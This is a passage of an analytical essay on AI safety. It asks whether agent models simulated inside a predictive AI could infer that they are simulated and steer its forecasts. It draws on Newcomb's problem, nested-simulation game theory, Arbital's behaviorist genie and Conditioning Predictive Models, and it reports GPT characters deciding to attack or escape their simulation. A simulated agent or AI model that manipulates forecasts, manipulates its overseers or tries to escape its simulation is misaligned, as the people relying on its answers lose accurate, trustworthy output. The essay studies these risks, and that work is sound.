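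An emulation of a person has whatever lets that person connect the facts she knows with her own point of view. Demski and Garrabrant discuss one suggestion for how an agent could do this, in which it keeps its knowledge from introspection separate from its hypotheses about the universe and links them with a "bridging hypothesis". They are not sure that this structure is right, and remark that it is not how one imagines babies learning. But people make the connection somehow, so an emulated adviser might compare "this deliberation is happening in an office" with "this deliberation is happening in a predictor". Facts stated from outside would not settle which is true, but she could assign each a probability, even if the predictor were made self-unaware.

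Byrnes considered a related case in which the agent being modelled is the oracle itself. After it has supplied a cure for cancer, newspapers report on the oracle in Mexico. Someone then asks it for a likely way that Alzheimer's disease will be cured. It predicts that scientists will ask the oracle in Mexico, so it must also predict what that oracle would tell them. If it wrongly modelled that oracle as manipulative, its answer would contain the manipulation. Byrnes thought such a specific error extremely unlikely but, as a precaution, suggested asking only about discoveries by people without access to any AI oracle. A mistaken description of the oracle from the outside would be enough to cause this error, even without any first-person belief.

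### A part that models its whole

An agent model is part of the predictor, which limits how well it can represent the predictor. If the agent model has n bits of memory, it can be in at most 2ⁿ different states. The predictor has those n bits and more, for a total of N, so it has 2ᴺ possible states. The agent model has too few states to represent each state of the predictor with a different one, so any representation it has of the predictor must leave something out.

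Demski and Garrabrant make the general point with two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his mind. Emmy lives in the environment she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it is, and a complete model of it would have to include a complete model of her. In their words, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Emmy could still know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions of her universe, which may be short to write down, but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. Similarly, an emulated adviser could know the principles the predictor works on without being able to compute its answers.

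If she tried to learn the forecast by running a copy of the predictor, the copy would have to emulate her running another copy, and so on without end. Interactive POMDPs avoid this regress by stopping at level 0.

*Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) concludes that nobody can simulate a universe from within it, partly because the simulations would nest inside one another without end. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, proves that exact self-simulation is mathematically possible after all. His universe consists of a computer and a finite environment. He assumes that a program could calculate how the whole universe evolves, and that the computer can run any program, with memory that can grow by any finite amount. Let w₀ be the environment's initial state and n the program that the computer starts with. Let g(Δt, w₀, n) be the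 state of everything, including the computer, after time Δt. A classic result, Kleene's second recursion theorem, then guarantees that for any chosen Δt there is a program n* such that

n*(w₀) = g(Δt, w₀, n*)

The left side is what the program outputs when it receives w₀. The right side is the state of the universe at Δt, given that the computer started with that same program.

Wolpert gives a simple way to do this. The computer records the environment's initial state and then only counts until Δt. Its own state at Δt is easy to describe because it consists of just the record and the count. After Δt, the computer uses the record to calculate the environment's state at Δt and writes down both states.

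The computer in this example finishes after Δt, and Wolpert proves that it always must. If it finished by Δt, its memory at that moment would have to hold a description of the whole universe at that moment, including the environment and everything in the memory itself. That description is longer than the memory's contents, so the memory cannot hold it. The result therefore comes too late to be a forecast of the universe at Δt.

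The same reasoning applies to an agent model if we treat the predictor as the universe and the agent model as the computer inside it. With unlimited memory and the right program, the agent model could reconstruct the predictor's exact state when it released the forecast, but only afterward. With a fixed amount of memory, it could not store the result. Both limits concern the predictor's complete state, so they don't prevent an agent model from guessing a single number that the predictor is about to release.

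### How rough the sketch can be

Wolpert leaves approximate simulation as an open problem, and an agent model needs only a very loose approximation to act on its situation. Byrnes made a similar point in a discussion of whether a system could simulate itself. He wrote that systems with a sense of self do not usually have perfect models of themselves, and that he didn't have one either. A predictor could correctly believe that it is a predictive world model running on some hardware, even if it had no idea which hardware, and it could then start looking for news stories about AI projects.

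The game theorist's calculation shows how little she needs. Suppose she gives probability p to being inside the predictor, and that influencing the forecast would be worth G to her if she is. Recommending replacement still costs her 1 either way. Its advantage is then

p × G − 1

Replacement becomes the better option when p exceeds one half if G is 2, or one in twenty if G is 20. To work this out, she needs a probability that she is in a forecast and an estimate of what the council will do when it reads one. She doesn't need to know the predictor's code, its hardware or its forecasts about everyone else.

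Demski and Garrabrant describe someone mapping an unfinished road. The builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. They only need to look at the map to do this, and don't need to know how the mapmaker works.

A rough sketch can also be mistaken. An emulated adviser might believe that the council does the opposite of what the forecast suggests, when it actually follows the forecast. She would then settle on repair, hoping to get a new bridge, and the council would repair the old one. Even so, the forecast could still be wrong about the living adviser, who was thinking only about the steel.

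## The argument that detail supplies the capacity

The emulated adviser could be wrong about the council because she had worked out her own theory of how it uses forecasts, which nobody had entered into the model. People who think the danger begins with detailed emulation are thinking of the ability to form such a theory. Their argument has two premises.

One argument is that an emulation keeps the living person's ability to reason about her situation. When the adviser wonders why the council wants her answer by Friday, or who will read it, she uses the same memory and inference that led her to suspect a faulty sensor. A programmer could hardly remove her ability to ask such questions without also damaging her judgement about steel.

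The other premise is that a coarse agent model runs no inference, so it contains only the information the predictor put into it. If its list of beliefs has one entry about steel and one about money, it will still have only those two after the predictor has used it a thousand times.

On this argument, only an emulation can surprise the predictor by acting on its situation. If a coarse model acts on its situation, the reason is already in its beliefs or utilities, where a programmer could find it before running the model. An emulation might do so for a reason that appears in none of its inputs, and nobody would find out until it had run.

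Taken literally, the premise about coarse models is false, because the version of the adviser that uses Bayes' rule does run inference. But that version cannot go beyond the possibilities on its list, so a weaker premise is enough for the argument, namely that no coarse model reaches a possibility missing from its inputs.

### What a capable agent has to know

A theorem about AI agents lends the premise some support. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that is good at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. "World model" is a loose term, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports that researchers use it for video generators and learned simulators, among other things. Richens and colleagues use it to mean the probability of each next state of the environment,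 given the current state and the agent's action. This is the agent's own model, not the predictor's world model discussed in earlier sections.

Their environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can see, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The researchers give the agent a goal, either a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's failure rate, δ (delta), is the limit on how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent.

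The proof relies on giving the agent either-or goals and observing which one it pursues. For example, a robot might be given an unreliable pump that starts on 35% of attempts. A researcher tells the robot either to raise its left arm and then get the pump to start at most k times in 20 attempts, or to raise its right arm and then get it to start more than k times. A competent robot chooses the likelier outcome, so it raises its right arm when k is 2 and its left when k is 15. It switches at k = 7, and 7 out of 20 is 0.35, so the researcher can infer the probability from the robot's choices without looking inside it.

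For an imperfect agent, the estimate P̂ that the researcher recovers differs from the true probability P by a limited amount:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is one half, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, the estimate is within 0.08 of the true value. The bound tightens as the goals get longer. In a test environment with 20 states and five actions, the method worked well even on agents that failed completely at some goals.

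Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not hold for agents that only pursue goals one step ahead. Such an agent can choose perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities, so it need not have learned them.

The choice formula for the adviser describes an agent of this short-sighted kind. The agent has two options, and the predictor has already worked out the utility of each, so the formula can be right every time without containing anything about steel or councils. The living adviser pursues many goals over months and years. To the extent that she succeeds, her behaviour encodes a good deal about how her surroundings work, and an emulation that matches her across all those goals must encode as much. A two-line description is too short to contain that knowledge, which any discovery about its own situation would have to start from.

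However, the theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information. Richens and colleagues state that it does not show how the agent uses the information or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. An imperfect agent can also be ignorant of rare events, and finding itself inside a forecast might be one of them.

Another gap is the assumption that the agent sees the whole state of its environment. An agent in a simulation cannot see that it is in one, or it would have nothing to discover. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops this assumption and also allows agents that choose partly at random, but the goals in the proof still concern the true state of the world. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, even a perfect agent may know nothing about what lies behind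 its observations. For example, an emulated adviser whose goals concerned only what appears on her screen could achieve them all without knowing whether the screen was in an office or a data centre.

The most serious gap in the argument is that the knowledge may come from the predictor rather than from its model of the agent. The predictor uses its own world model to work out which recommendation best serves the three-line game theorist. If it did the same for a great many long-range goals, the choices it predicted for her could be as competent as the theorem requires, even though her three lines would still contain almost no knowledge. The theorem would then apply to the three lines together with the predictor's calculation. So the premise that a coarse model discovers nothing is plausible for the written description, but much less secure once a predictor is using it.

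### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the case of an agent inside a predictor that philosophers have thought about most. A predictor examines you and then prepares two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to take both. The predictor is almost always right, and the contents of the boxes can't change by the time you choose.

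People who take one box point out that one-boxers nearly always leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. Evidential decision theory supports taking one box, because it ranks an action by how good an outcome you should expect on learning that you had taken it. People who take both boxes reply that the million is already there or it isn't, and that taking both gets them $1,000 more in either case. Causal decision theory supports taking both, because it ranks actions by their effects.

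The statistician Radford Neal argues in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) that the highly accurate predictor in Newcomb's problem would need nearly all of a person's memory, because any part of it might affect a hard choice, and some way to compute what the person will do with it. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), he adds that the choice might depend on whether an old memory happens to surface or a pencil lead breaks during a calculation. He concludes that near-perfect prediction requires a detailed simulation of the person's thoughts and of the room she is in.

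Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On that view, the simulation is conscious and its thoughts are just like yours, so you cannot know that you are not the simulation.

Let p be your probability that you are. If you are the simulation, taking one box makes the predictor put $1,000,000 in the real opaque box, and taking both makes it leave the box empty. If you are the real chooser, taking one box costs you $1,000. Provided that you care about the real chooser's money in both cases, one box is the better choice when

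1,000,000 × p > 1,000 × (1 − p)

Adding 1,000p to both sides gives 1,001,000p > 1,000, so p must be more than 1 in 1,001. Neal sets p at one half, because there is one simulation and one real chooser and they have the same evidence. Taking one box is then worth $499,500 more on average. Even someone who was 99% sure of being the real chooser should take one box. Causal decision theory now recommends the same choice as its rival, because a simulated choice causes the money to be in the box.

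The game theorist's calculation about the bridge had much the same form, but the threshold is far lower here because the prize is a thousand times the cost. A chooser can pass it without noticing anything odd, as long as she takes the possibility slightly seriously.

The proviso about caring matters because the predictor will presumably switch the simulation off whatever it chooses. A simulation that cared only about itself would therefore have no stake in the choice and might as well choose as if it were real. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in a being that has the real chooser's thoughts and is never sure that it isn't the real chooser. His 2006 paper also mentions a chooser who always meant to give the money to a good cause, for whom the question hardly arises. The same is true of the adviser if she wants the new bridge for the city's sake.

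Consciousness matters less than Neal's wording suggests. He allows that someone might think simulations are unconscious and conclude, because she is conscious, that she is the real one. An accurate simulation of her would reason the same way and wrongly conclude that it was real. She and the simulation would each take both boxes. The simulation would make this choice whether or not it was conscious, because its choice depends on what she believes about consciousness.

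Neal's claim that accuracy requires simulation is weaker. A philosopher who has argued for thirty years for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is easy to predict from her list of publications. But Neal's claim is about predicting nearly everybody correctly, including people who waver. *Mindcrime*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the general tendency of models to become more like simulations as they become more accurate. A rough model of an aeroplane needs only its shape, mass and engine power. A model that engineers can use has to calculate the flow of air over the wings, and the finer its predictions, the more the calculation resembles a simulated flight. The same would happen with models of people, but only where a rough model keeps getting them wrong.

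An emulated chooser might also take account of how the predictor uses her answer. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations and goes with the majority. A chooser who knows this can gain by occasionally taking both boxes at random, because a single simulation that takes both boxes would not change the majority. By his payoff formula, she does best by doing this about once in 6,000 times, which gains her about eight cents on average.

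The forecast is still correct, because the real chooser knows how the predictor works, has the same doubt about where she is, and takes one box just as the simulation did. A faithful emulation of the adviser would likewise start with the living adviser's memories and suspicions. The two would diverge only if the emulation saw some sign of its situation that the living adviser never sees.

### Prediction without a simulation

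In the more ordinary version that Neal works through, the predictor instead uses records of past choices. It sorts people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and fills the opaque box only if most people in the chooser's category took one box.

Such a predictor would be far from perfect, but evidential decision theory recommends one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in what they read, what they eat and which church they attend. Some of these differences correlate with how they think about the boxes. A predictor with access to church membership lists or library lending records might be right 80% of the time.

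A lending record contains nothing that thinks about boxes, so a chooser in this town has no reason to suspect that she is inside the predictor. Her p is therefore zero, which makes the left side of the inequality zero. The right side is $1,000, so the argument for taking only one box fails, and Neal recommends taking both.

He supports this advice with a version in which the predictor makes one prediction for the whole population. If most people are one-boxers, everybody finds a million dollars in the opaque box, and if most are two-boxers, nobody does. People who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than people who take one, although they expect to leave poor.

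Some philosophers still take one box when the predictor uses only statistics. Neal cites Arif Ahmed, who holds that a choice can be good because of what it indicates, even if it doesn't affect what is in the box. That dispute is about whether such indications should guide a choice, and neither side believes the chooser might be an entry in the library's records.

Neal's contrast between a simulation and a table of statistics fits the argument about detail well, because only the simulation gives the chooser a reason to act on the possibility that she is simulated. But the two cases leave out the coarse agent models that matter for the dispute, which, unlike a table of statistics, ascribe beliefs and goals to people. Suppose a predictor describes a chooser as someone who wants the real chooser to get the money and gives a probability of 0.01 to being a simulation. Taking one box is then worth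 $10,000 to her and costs $990, so the choice formula predicts that she will take one box, as the emulation does, even though the description contains no thinking.

### Agents that simulate each other

Copying a human brain exactly may be impossible, because quantum physics does not allow anyone to duplicate an unknown state. Neal notes that a program on an ordinary digital computer can be copied exactly. A predictor could run the copy on a faster machine, in the same artificial surroundings, and know in advance exactly what the original will do.

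*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies what happens when two AI agents know that this is possible. The agents face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each can cooperate or defect. For example, each might get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 instead of 3.

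Now suppose a machine first simulates the two agents playing the game and shows them the simulation. This does not help if the simulated agents see no simulation of their own. The real agents can then tell they are real, because they have just watched a simulation, and they defect as before.

Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, whose agents watch another, and so on. At each level the machine has a small chance, say 1%, of refusing to go deeper, so the chain always ends. An agent can count the simulations it has watched, but it cannot tell how many further agents are watching it. If each level is 99% likely to start another, the probability that an agent is n levels below reality is

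0.99ⁿ × 0.01

With n = 0, this gives a probability of only 0.01 that the agent is real.

Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have watched somebody defect. An agent that defects gains 2 if it is real, since it gets 5 instead of 3. If it is simulated, every agent above it sees the defection and defects in turn, so the real agents get 1 each instead of 3. The expected gain from defecting is 0.01 × 2 − 0.99 × 2 = −1.96, so cooperating is better. As in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem, the simulated agents have to care about what happens in reality, which Kovarik and colleagues assume. They prove that this setup is equivalent to repeating the game with no fixed end, where agents can also sustain cooperation.

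The result holds whichever side is right about Newcomb's problem, because a simulated agent affects the real outcome in an ordinary way, through the agents above it that watch what it does. The result also doesn't require a detailed agent, since Kovarik and colleagues count a short script as an "AI agent". In their example, Alice and Bob would each give a large sum to the same charity if the other did. Each writes a program that reads a list of past donations and returns an amount. A trusted third party runs the programs in nested simulations and donates what the top-level copies return. Neither program could detect whether it was the top-level copy, and a program that matched generous donations with generous donations would behave as the situation requires.

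Kovarik and colleagues add that many simple agents do not reason about whether they are in a simulation, but that a programmer could easily write such reasoning into a rule-based agent. This refutes the claim that only emulations can act on their situation. It does not refute the narrower claim that only an emulation can come up with the idea unaided, because Alice's program behaves as if it might be a simulation only because Alice thought of that and wrote it to do so.

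### The behaviorist genie

If detail is what enables a model of an agent to model its own situation, one remedy is to forbid detailed emulations. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* proposes an AI that may model minds only with an approved class of models. A genie is an AI that carries out limited tasks on command, and Arbital compares the behaviorist kind to the psychologists who followed B. F. Skinner and avoided talking about the inner details of people's minds. Such an AI could still be very good with physical things, and Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* suggests that it might invent nanotechnology.

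In the bridge example, the approved class might include the choice formula, with or without Bayes' rule, and exclude any model that reproduces the adviser's train of thought. No model in that class could produce the hypothesis that a forecast exists unless its inputs mentioned the forecast.

According to Arbital, the restriction might ease several problems at once. An AI with only a crude model of its programmers would find it hard to manipulate them. An AI that understood little about minds would also find it harder to improve its own. The restriction would keep it from modelling distant superintelligences, which may be dangerous to model even in outline. There is also a moral reason for the restriction, which is that a detailed enough model of an unhappy person might itself be an unhappy person.

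Arbital calls the restriction very severe, because an AI that cannot model people in depth has trouble learning what they value, or even what they mean by a command. Designers would still have to solve most of the problem of getting the AI to accept correction. A predictor would be less accurate under the restriction, and the council would have to rely on the forecast that missed the faulty sensor. Scientist AI, when used as a guardrail, would have to judge a capable and deceptive system using only approved models of it.

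The limit may be harder to enforce than to accept. The AI would have to recognise whenever it was modelling a person, including when it was modelling something that people partly affect, such as the price of steel, the traffic on the bridge or the wording of the inspection report. Human monitors could approve each new subject before the AI modelled it, but Arbital points out that an AI might try to model a new one every second.

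An automatic check would need what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, calls a nonperson predicate, a test that answers either "not a person" or "don't know" for a given computation. It may answer "don't know" any number of times, but it must never clear a computation that is a person. A test that clears only the empty program meets this condition but is useless, so the test must also clear models that predict people well. According to Arbital, this is likely to be very difficult. Philosophers disagree sharply about which computations are conscious, and no broad category of programs is safe to clear as a whole. Even a simulation of gravity could in principle contain orbiting bodies that form a computer running a person.

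Such a test would also not quite measure what matters for the argument about detail, which is whether a computation can work out its own situation. It might clear an unconscious program that could work this out and hold back an emulated farmer who never would.

Loopholes are another problem. When designers block the best way for an advanced AI to reach a goal, the AI tends to turn to the next best way, which is often similar to the blocked one. Arbital's term for this is the "nearest unblocked strategy." If the best model of a person is off limits, the next best is unusually likely to be something strange that still contains a mind. Arbital's discussion is about an AI that pursues goals, but training for accuracy could have a similar effect on a predictor. If it were barred from emulating the adviser, it might develop a very elaborate model of the document that will contain her recommendation.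 To predict the document's last line, that model might reproduce her doubts about the sensor one after another, even though it is nominally a model of a document and not of a mind.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, commented on Arbital's page that the idea might become relevant one day but was not worth thinking about until people ran out of more urgent problems. He said he would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He thought they would do so only if every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed and either the world or some group able to take it over was extremely well coordinated.

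He also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. He found it hard to imagine designers who had more or less solved the problem of controlling AI and then ran into trouble because the AI started thinking about people. He thought that would be "a super scary bug that indicates something deeply wrong", and that it would probably cause some other harm if the designers avoided this one.

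The objection about usefulness is weaker for a predictor than for a genie that must understand its orders. The short programs of Jha and colleagues did well without ascribing any beliefs, so limiting detail might reduce accuracy only slightly on routine questions. It would reduce accuracy most on hard questions, where people would most want a capable predictor. Christiano's other objection applies however much accuracy is lost. If an emulated adviser can steer the council just by having an opinion about forecasts, the predictor is giving the council her choices as its own answers, and a cruder model of her would not change that.

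## Whether a detailed emulation would notice that it is simulated

An emulated adviser with the living adviser's memory and judgement could work out that she is part of a forecast if her surroundings contained evidence of it. But if the predictor copied her surroundings as faithfully as her mind, she would have no such evidence.

### Same evidence, same belief

Bayes' rule has a form that compares two hypotheses directly:

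P(S | e) / P(R | e) = P(S) / P(R) × P(e | S) / P(e | R)

Here S is "I am part of a forecast", R is "I am the living adviser", and e is what she has just observed. P(S) / P(R) is the odds she gave to being in a forecast before she observed e. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable e is under S and under R.

Suppose the predictor gives the emulation an office, a deadline and an inspection report just like the real ones. Everything she sees is then as probable in the forecast as in the real office, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her odds of being simulated don't change. If they were 1 to 1,000 in the morning, they are still 1 to 1,000 after she reads the report, argues with a colleague and walks home. Greater intelligence would not help her, because the evidence contains no information about whether she is simulated.

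The probabilities in the formula are the emulated adviser's own estimates, and they may be wrong. She might think that coincidences are typical of simulations, and so raise her odds of being simulated when two colleagues arrive in the same coat. But if the emulation is faithful, the living adviser has the same theory and sees the same coats, so she raises her odds by the same amount.

The adviser and her emulation also start with the same probability of being simulated, which can be high. Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, assumes that simulated and real experiences are indistinguishable and concludes that your probability of being simulated should equal the share of people with experiences like ours who are simulated. If the living adviser learned that the council's predictor runs 99 emulations of her for every forecast, similar reasoning would lead her and each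 of the 99 to assign a probability of 0.99 to being an emulation, even if they had seen nothing odd.

### Flaws that only the emulation sees

*Conditioning Predictive Models* expects any simulation to contain some inaccuracies, which a simulated person might notice. Suppose the emulated adviser opens a photograph of the north pier twice, and the rust is in a different place the second time. In a real office, this would mean that somebody had replaced the file or that she had misremembered it. If such anomalies occur in 1 of every 1,000 real histories and 1 of every 10 simulated ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.001 = 100. Noticing one would then raise her odds of being simulated from 1:1,000 to 1:10, a probability of about 0.09. A month without an anomaly gives a ratio of 0.9 / 0.999, which would lower her odds slightly, to about 1:1,110.

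Whether a probability of 0.09 changes her choice depends on her stakes. Suppose that, like the game theorist with the higher stakes, she would switch from repair to replacement once her probability passed one in twenty. A single anomaly would then make her switch. Her emulation would switch in 1 of 10 simulated histories, so a predictor that averaged over many runs would put the chance of replacement at 0.1, when it is really 0.001. If her threshold were one half, the anomaly would not change her choice.

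A mistake in the simulation does not always produce an anomaly. If the predictor wrongly puts a woman's office on the third floor and gives her emulation memories of a third-floor office, the emulation has no inconsistency to notice. It can only detect a disagreement between two things it has access to, or a gap where something should be. For example, a predictor working from public records has no way to learn the name of the woman's first teacher. When the emulation tries to remember the name, it may find nothing, or a different name each time.

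*Conditioning Predictive Models* also expects a predictor to simulate a writer's immediate surroundings in more detail than distant things. Clashes would then be more likely when the emulated adviser telephones a steel supplier abroad than when she looks at her desk. Bostrom thinks that a simulator could leave out most of the microscopic world and fill it in whenever somebody looked through an electron microscope. He allows that a simulation may have to include computers down to single logic elements, because people can check their results independently. His simulators have enough computing power to track what everyone believes, but a predictor that has to answer the council by Friday would have much less to spare.

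The adviser is more likely to notice that she is simulated if the predictor adds detail to her mind, because she becomes better at spotting flaws. Adding detail to her surroundings makes her less likely to notice, because it leaves fewer flaws. She is therefore most likely to notice if the predictor emulates her closely and models everything else roughly. In a world of flat polygons in five colours, the people would probably also be too crude to find the polygons strange.

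### Questions about unlikely worlds

Even a perfectly consistent world can make its inhabitants suspicious if it is unlikely. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a hypothetical case in which people run a company by having a language model simulate an interview with a successful chief executive such as Bill Gates. The simulated Gates might realize that somebody was using his answers to run a company and conclude that he was in a simulation, and it is unclear how he would then behave.

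The same paper finds this problem in one of its own proposals. To stop a predictor's answers from influencing the events they describe, people could commit to ignoring the answers whenever a truly random number generator produces a certain number. They would then ask the predictor what happens in a world where that number came up. Everybody in the simulated world would see an event that is very unlikely in reality but certain in a simulation built for this question. If the number has a one in a million chance of coming up, a simulated researcher who sees it could multiply the odds of being in a simulation by a million, so odds of 1 to 1,000 would become 1,000 to 1.

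Making the simulation more accurate would not solve this, because the suspicion comes from the question. A real researcher who knew about the plan and saw that number come up would reason the same way, so the emulation correctly predicts what she would do. But the people asking the question would get work from researchers who were almost sure they were simulated, when they wanted the work researchers would do on an ordinary day.

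The remedy in *Conditioning Predictive Models* is to ask only about situations that are plausible in the real world and would not arouse suspicion. This is fairly easy when people write the description themselves, but harder when they train the predictor on human ratings of its answers. Such training can have the same effect as adding a condition to every question, and because nobody has written that condition down, it may accidentally be implausible.

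### Would the predictor fix a flaw that it can depict?

The story of the changed photograph faces a good objection. A predictor is meant to produce likely histories, and photographs in real offices do not change. To depict the adviser noticing the change, the predictor must have the information that the photograph changed, so it could instead produce a likelier history in which the photograph stays the same. On this view, an agent that "breaks out" of a simulation is a modelling error like any other, and whatever lets a capable predictor correct a wrong steel price should let it correct this error too.

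The objection is weakest for detailed emulations, the models it most needs to cover. It holds for novels, where a character cannot point out a contradiction that the novelist has overlooked, because the novelist has to write the character's remark. It also holds for coarse agent models, in which the predictor would have to ascribe the belief that "the photograph has changed", whereas an emulation would compute it. The predictor might generate the photograph twice, with small differences that no other part of it compares. The emulated adviser compares the two pictures because she is looking for rust, and until she does, nothing in the predictor represents them as inconsistent.

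A predictor may also recognise a flaw too late to avoid it. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* describes how GPT-3, an early language model, might write a story set in Victorian times and have a character take out her cell phone. GPT-3 then has to predict how the text would continue if a person had included the phone on purpose. A dream or a simulation would explain the phone, so the characters begin discussing the inconsistencies in their world. By the time GPT-3 can use the information that something is wrong, the phone is already part of the story it has to continue.

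A predictor that can rewind the simulation has more options. Bostrom suggests that the director of a simulation could edit the brain of anyone who noticed an anomaly, or go back a few seconds and rerun the scene in a way that avoids it. Rerunning works if the director repairs the flaw, but discarding the runs in which somebody noticed would bias the forecast. Suppose that in 50 of 100 runs the adviser reads the report closely and recommends repair, and in the other 50 she skims it and recommends replacement. In ten of the close-reading runs, she notices something wrong with her world. If the predictor discards those ten, 50 of the remaining 90 runs end in replacement, and the forecast probability of replacement rises from 0.5 to 0.56 because the runs in which she was most attentive are missing.

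Some flaws in an emulation are easy to recognise but almost impossible to repair. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* gives the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody has published. Finding the primes is extremely hard, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. If the council asks about a future year in which a newspaper has printed the primes, the predictor will print wrong digits because it doesn't have the right ones. An emulated adviser with a computer can discover the error in a second.

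The post considers avoiding this by stating in the question that somebody knows the factors, which is easy to believe, but raises the concern that a simulated person who is so easily fooled may judge other things badly too. This is much less of a problem for a coarse agent model, since the predictor can add "she checked the factors and they were right" to the list of beliefs. An emulated person who multiplies the supposed factors gets the wrong product unless the predictor also interferes with her arithmetic. The predictor could leave such facts out of the simulated world, but RSA-2048 is only one of a great many possible checks, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* says it would be tricky to be confident that none remained.

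The predictor might instead make the people it simulates unable to notice inconsistencies, which *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls "inconsistency blindness". It could probably do this because it controls their hidden states, but it is not obvious that it would do so, because the blindness might make the simulation less accurate. With this blindness, the adviser might never have suspected the sensor.

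*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* suggests the milder restriction of describing the simulated person as highly sceptical of arguments about simulations. She would still notice details such as the changed photograph, but would attribute the change to a careless colleague. However, this description adds another condition to the simulated world, which may make it less like the real one. If the real adviser takes such arguments seriously, the predictor would be forecasting what a different person would do.

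Training corrects errors of this kind only when somebody compares the forecast with what happened, but many useful questions are about things that never happen. For example, the council's staff might ask what the adviser would recommend if they moved her deadline to tomorrow. Suppose the emulated adviser finds the sudden deadline so odd that she suspects a simulation and gives a reckless answer. Because of this forecast, the staff leave the deadline alone, so nobody learns that the living adviser would have grumbled and recommended repair, and the error goes uncorrected.

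Agents that break out are modelling errors, as the objection holds, and a better predictor would make fewer of them. A wrong steel price may favour repair or replacement, depending on whether it is too high or too low. But an emulated adviser who has noticed that she is simulated and wants a new bridge will push the forecast towards a new bridge every time she understands the council correctly.

### When the living adviser would be suspicious too

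Some real people believe that they live in a simulation, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats it as harmless for a predictor to simulate them with that belief. The belief causes trouble when it makes simulated people behave differently from the real ones, for instance because they have found direct evidence and started trying to influence the world outside. If a colleague really did replace the photograph of the pier, the living adviser also sees the rust move, becomes as suspicious as her emulation, and changes her recommendation in the same way. The forecast is then correct, just as Newcomb's predictor is correct about a chooser who shares her simulation's doubts.

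Mild suspicion of being simulated may not change an agent's behavior much. Bostrom argues that people should go about their business even if the simulation hypothesis is true, and *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* observes that people often reason about the hypothesis without letting it influence their actions much. A faithful emulation would copy this indifference. It is less clear that the indifference would last if the odds of being simulated were 1,000 to 1, which hardly anybody has had reason to accept.

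A correct forecast of the adviser's recommendation can also be a poor guide to the bridge's condition. If the living adviser and her emulation both recommend replacement because each thinks she may be influencing a forecast, the council learns what she will recommend but nothing about the state of the steel.

An emulation of the adviser who dislikes being predictable may see a forecast that the living adviser never sees, however well the predictor models her office. Before the software around Scientist AI can settle on 0.6 for her, the predictor may have to work out how she would respond to other numbers. If it does this by emulation, some emulated advisers will read a forecast of 0.8, which the software never releases. An emulated adviser who knows how the software works, and knows herself well enough to see that 0.8 is wrong about her, could conclude that she is in a trial run.

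If she wants a new bridge, she might then try to use this by responding to 0.8 with a probability of exactly 0.8 of recommending replacement, so that the number passes the software's test and reaches the council. But then the software might release 0.8, and the living adviser might be the one reading it, so the number proves that she is in a trial run only if she does nothing to make it come true.

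## What language models show about noticing

Researchers cannot yet emulate a person closely enough to find out whether she would notice, so language models are the nearest available evidence. A language model predicts text, and when someone in the text is speaking, it has to predict what that person would say next. The network is the predictor, and the character whose words it writes is an agent model.

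The evidence is indirect because what the network recognises and what the character infers appear in the same text. Suppose a character remarks that she seems to be in a simulation. She may have inferred this from something odd in her surroundings, or the network may have recognised the kind of story in which people say such things and given her the belief. Few tests can tell which happened.

Chakrabarti (2023), in *Situational awareness example*, describes informal sessions with GPT-4 and with code-davinci-002, an early model that only continued text. After inconsistencies built up in the story, characters sometimes asked whether they were in a simulation, but they rarely did anything about it. He then told two characters at the start that they were simulated. In one continuation they decided to attack the simulation, and in another they began looking for a way to escape. A third turned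 into nonsense, which he thought the model had probably picked up from Stanislaw Lem, the novelist who invented the characters. He did not find the talk of simulation very surprising, because simulated worlds are common in films and philosophy, and he called his observations weak hunches.

Most models in use today mainly write one character, an AI assistant that the developer has trained the network to play. *Situational awareness in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that testing particular characters like this one matters more than testing the network behind them. But the assistant has a much easier task than the emulated adviser, who remembers an office and a childhood, because the assistant already describes itself as an AI. *Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs* reports that models score higher on questions about their own situation if the prompt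 states that they are language models. An ascribed belief then supplies part of what the adviser would have to infer.

### Telling a test from real use

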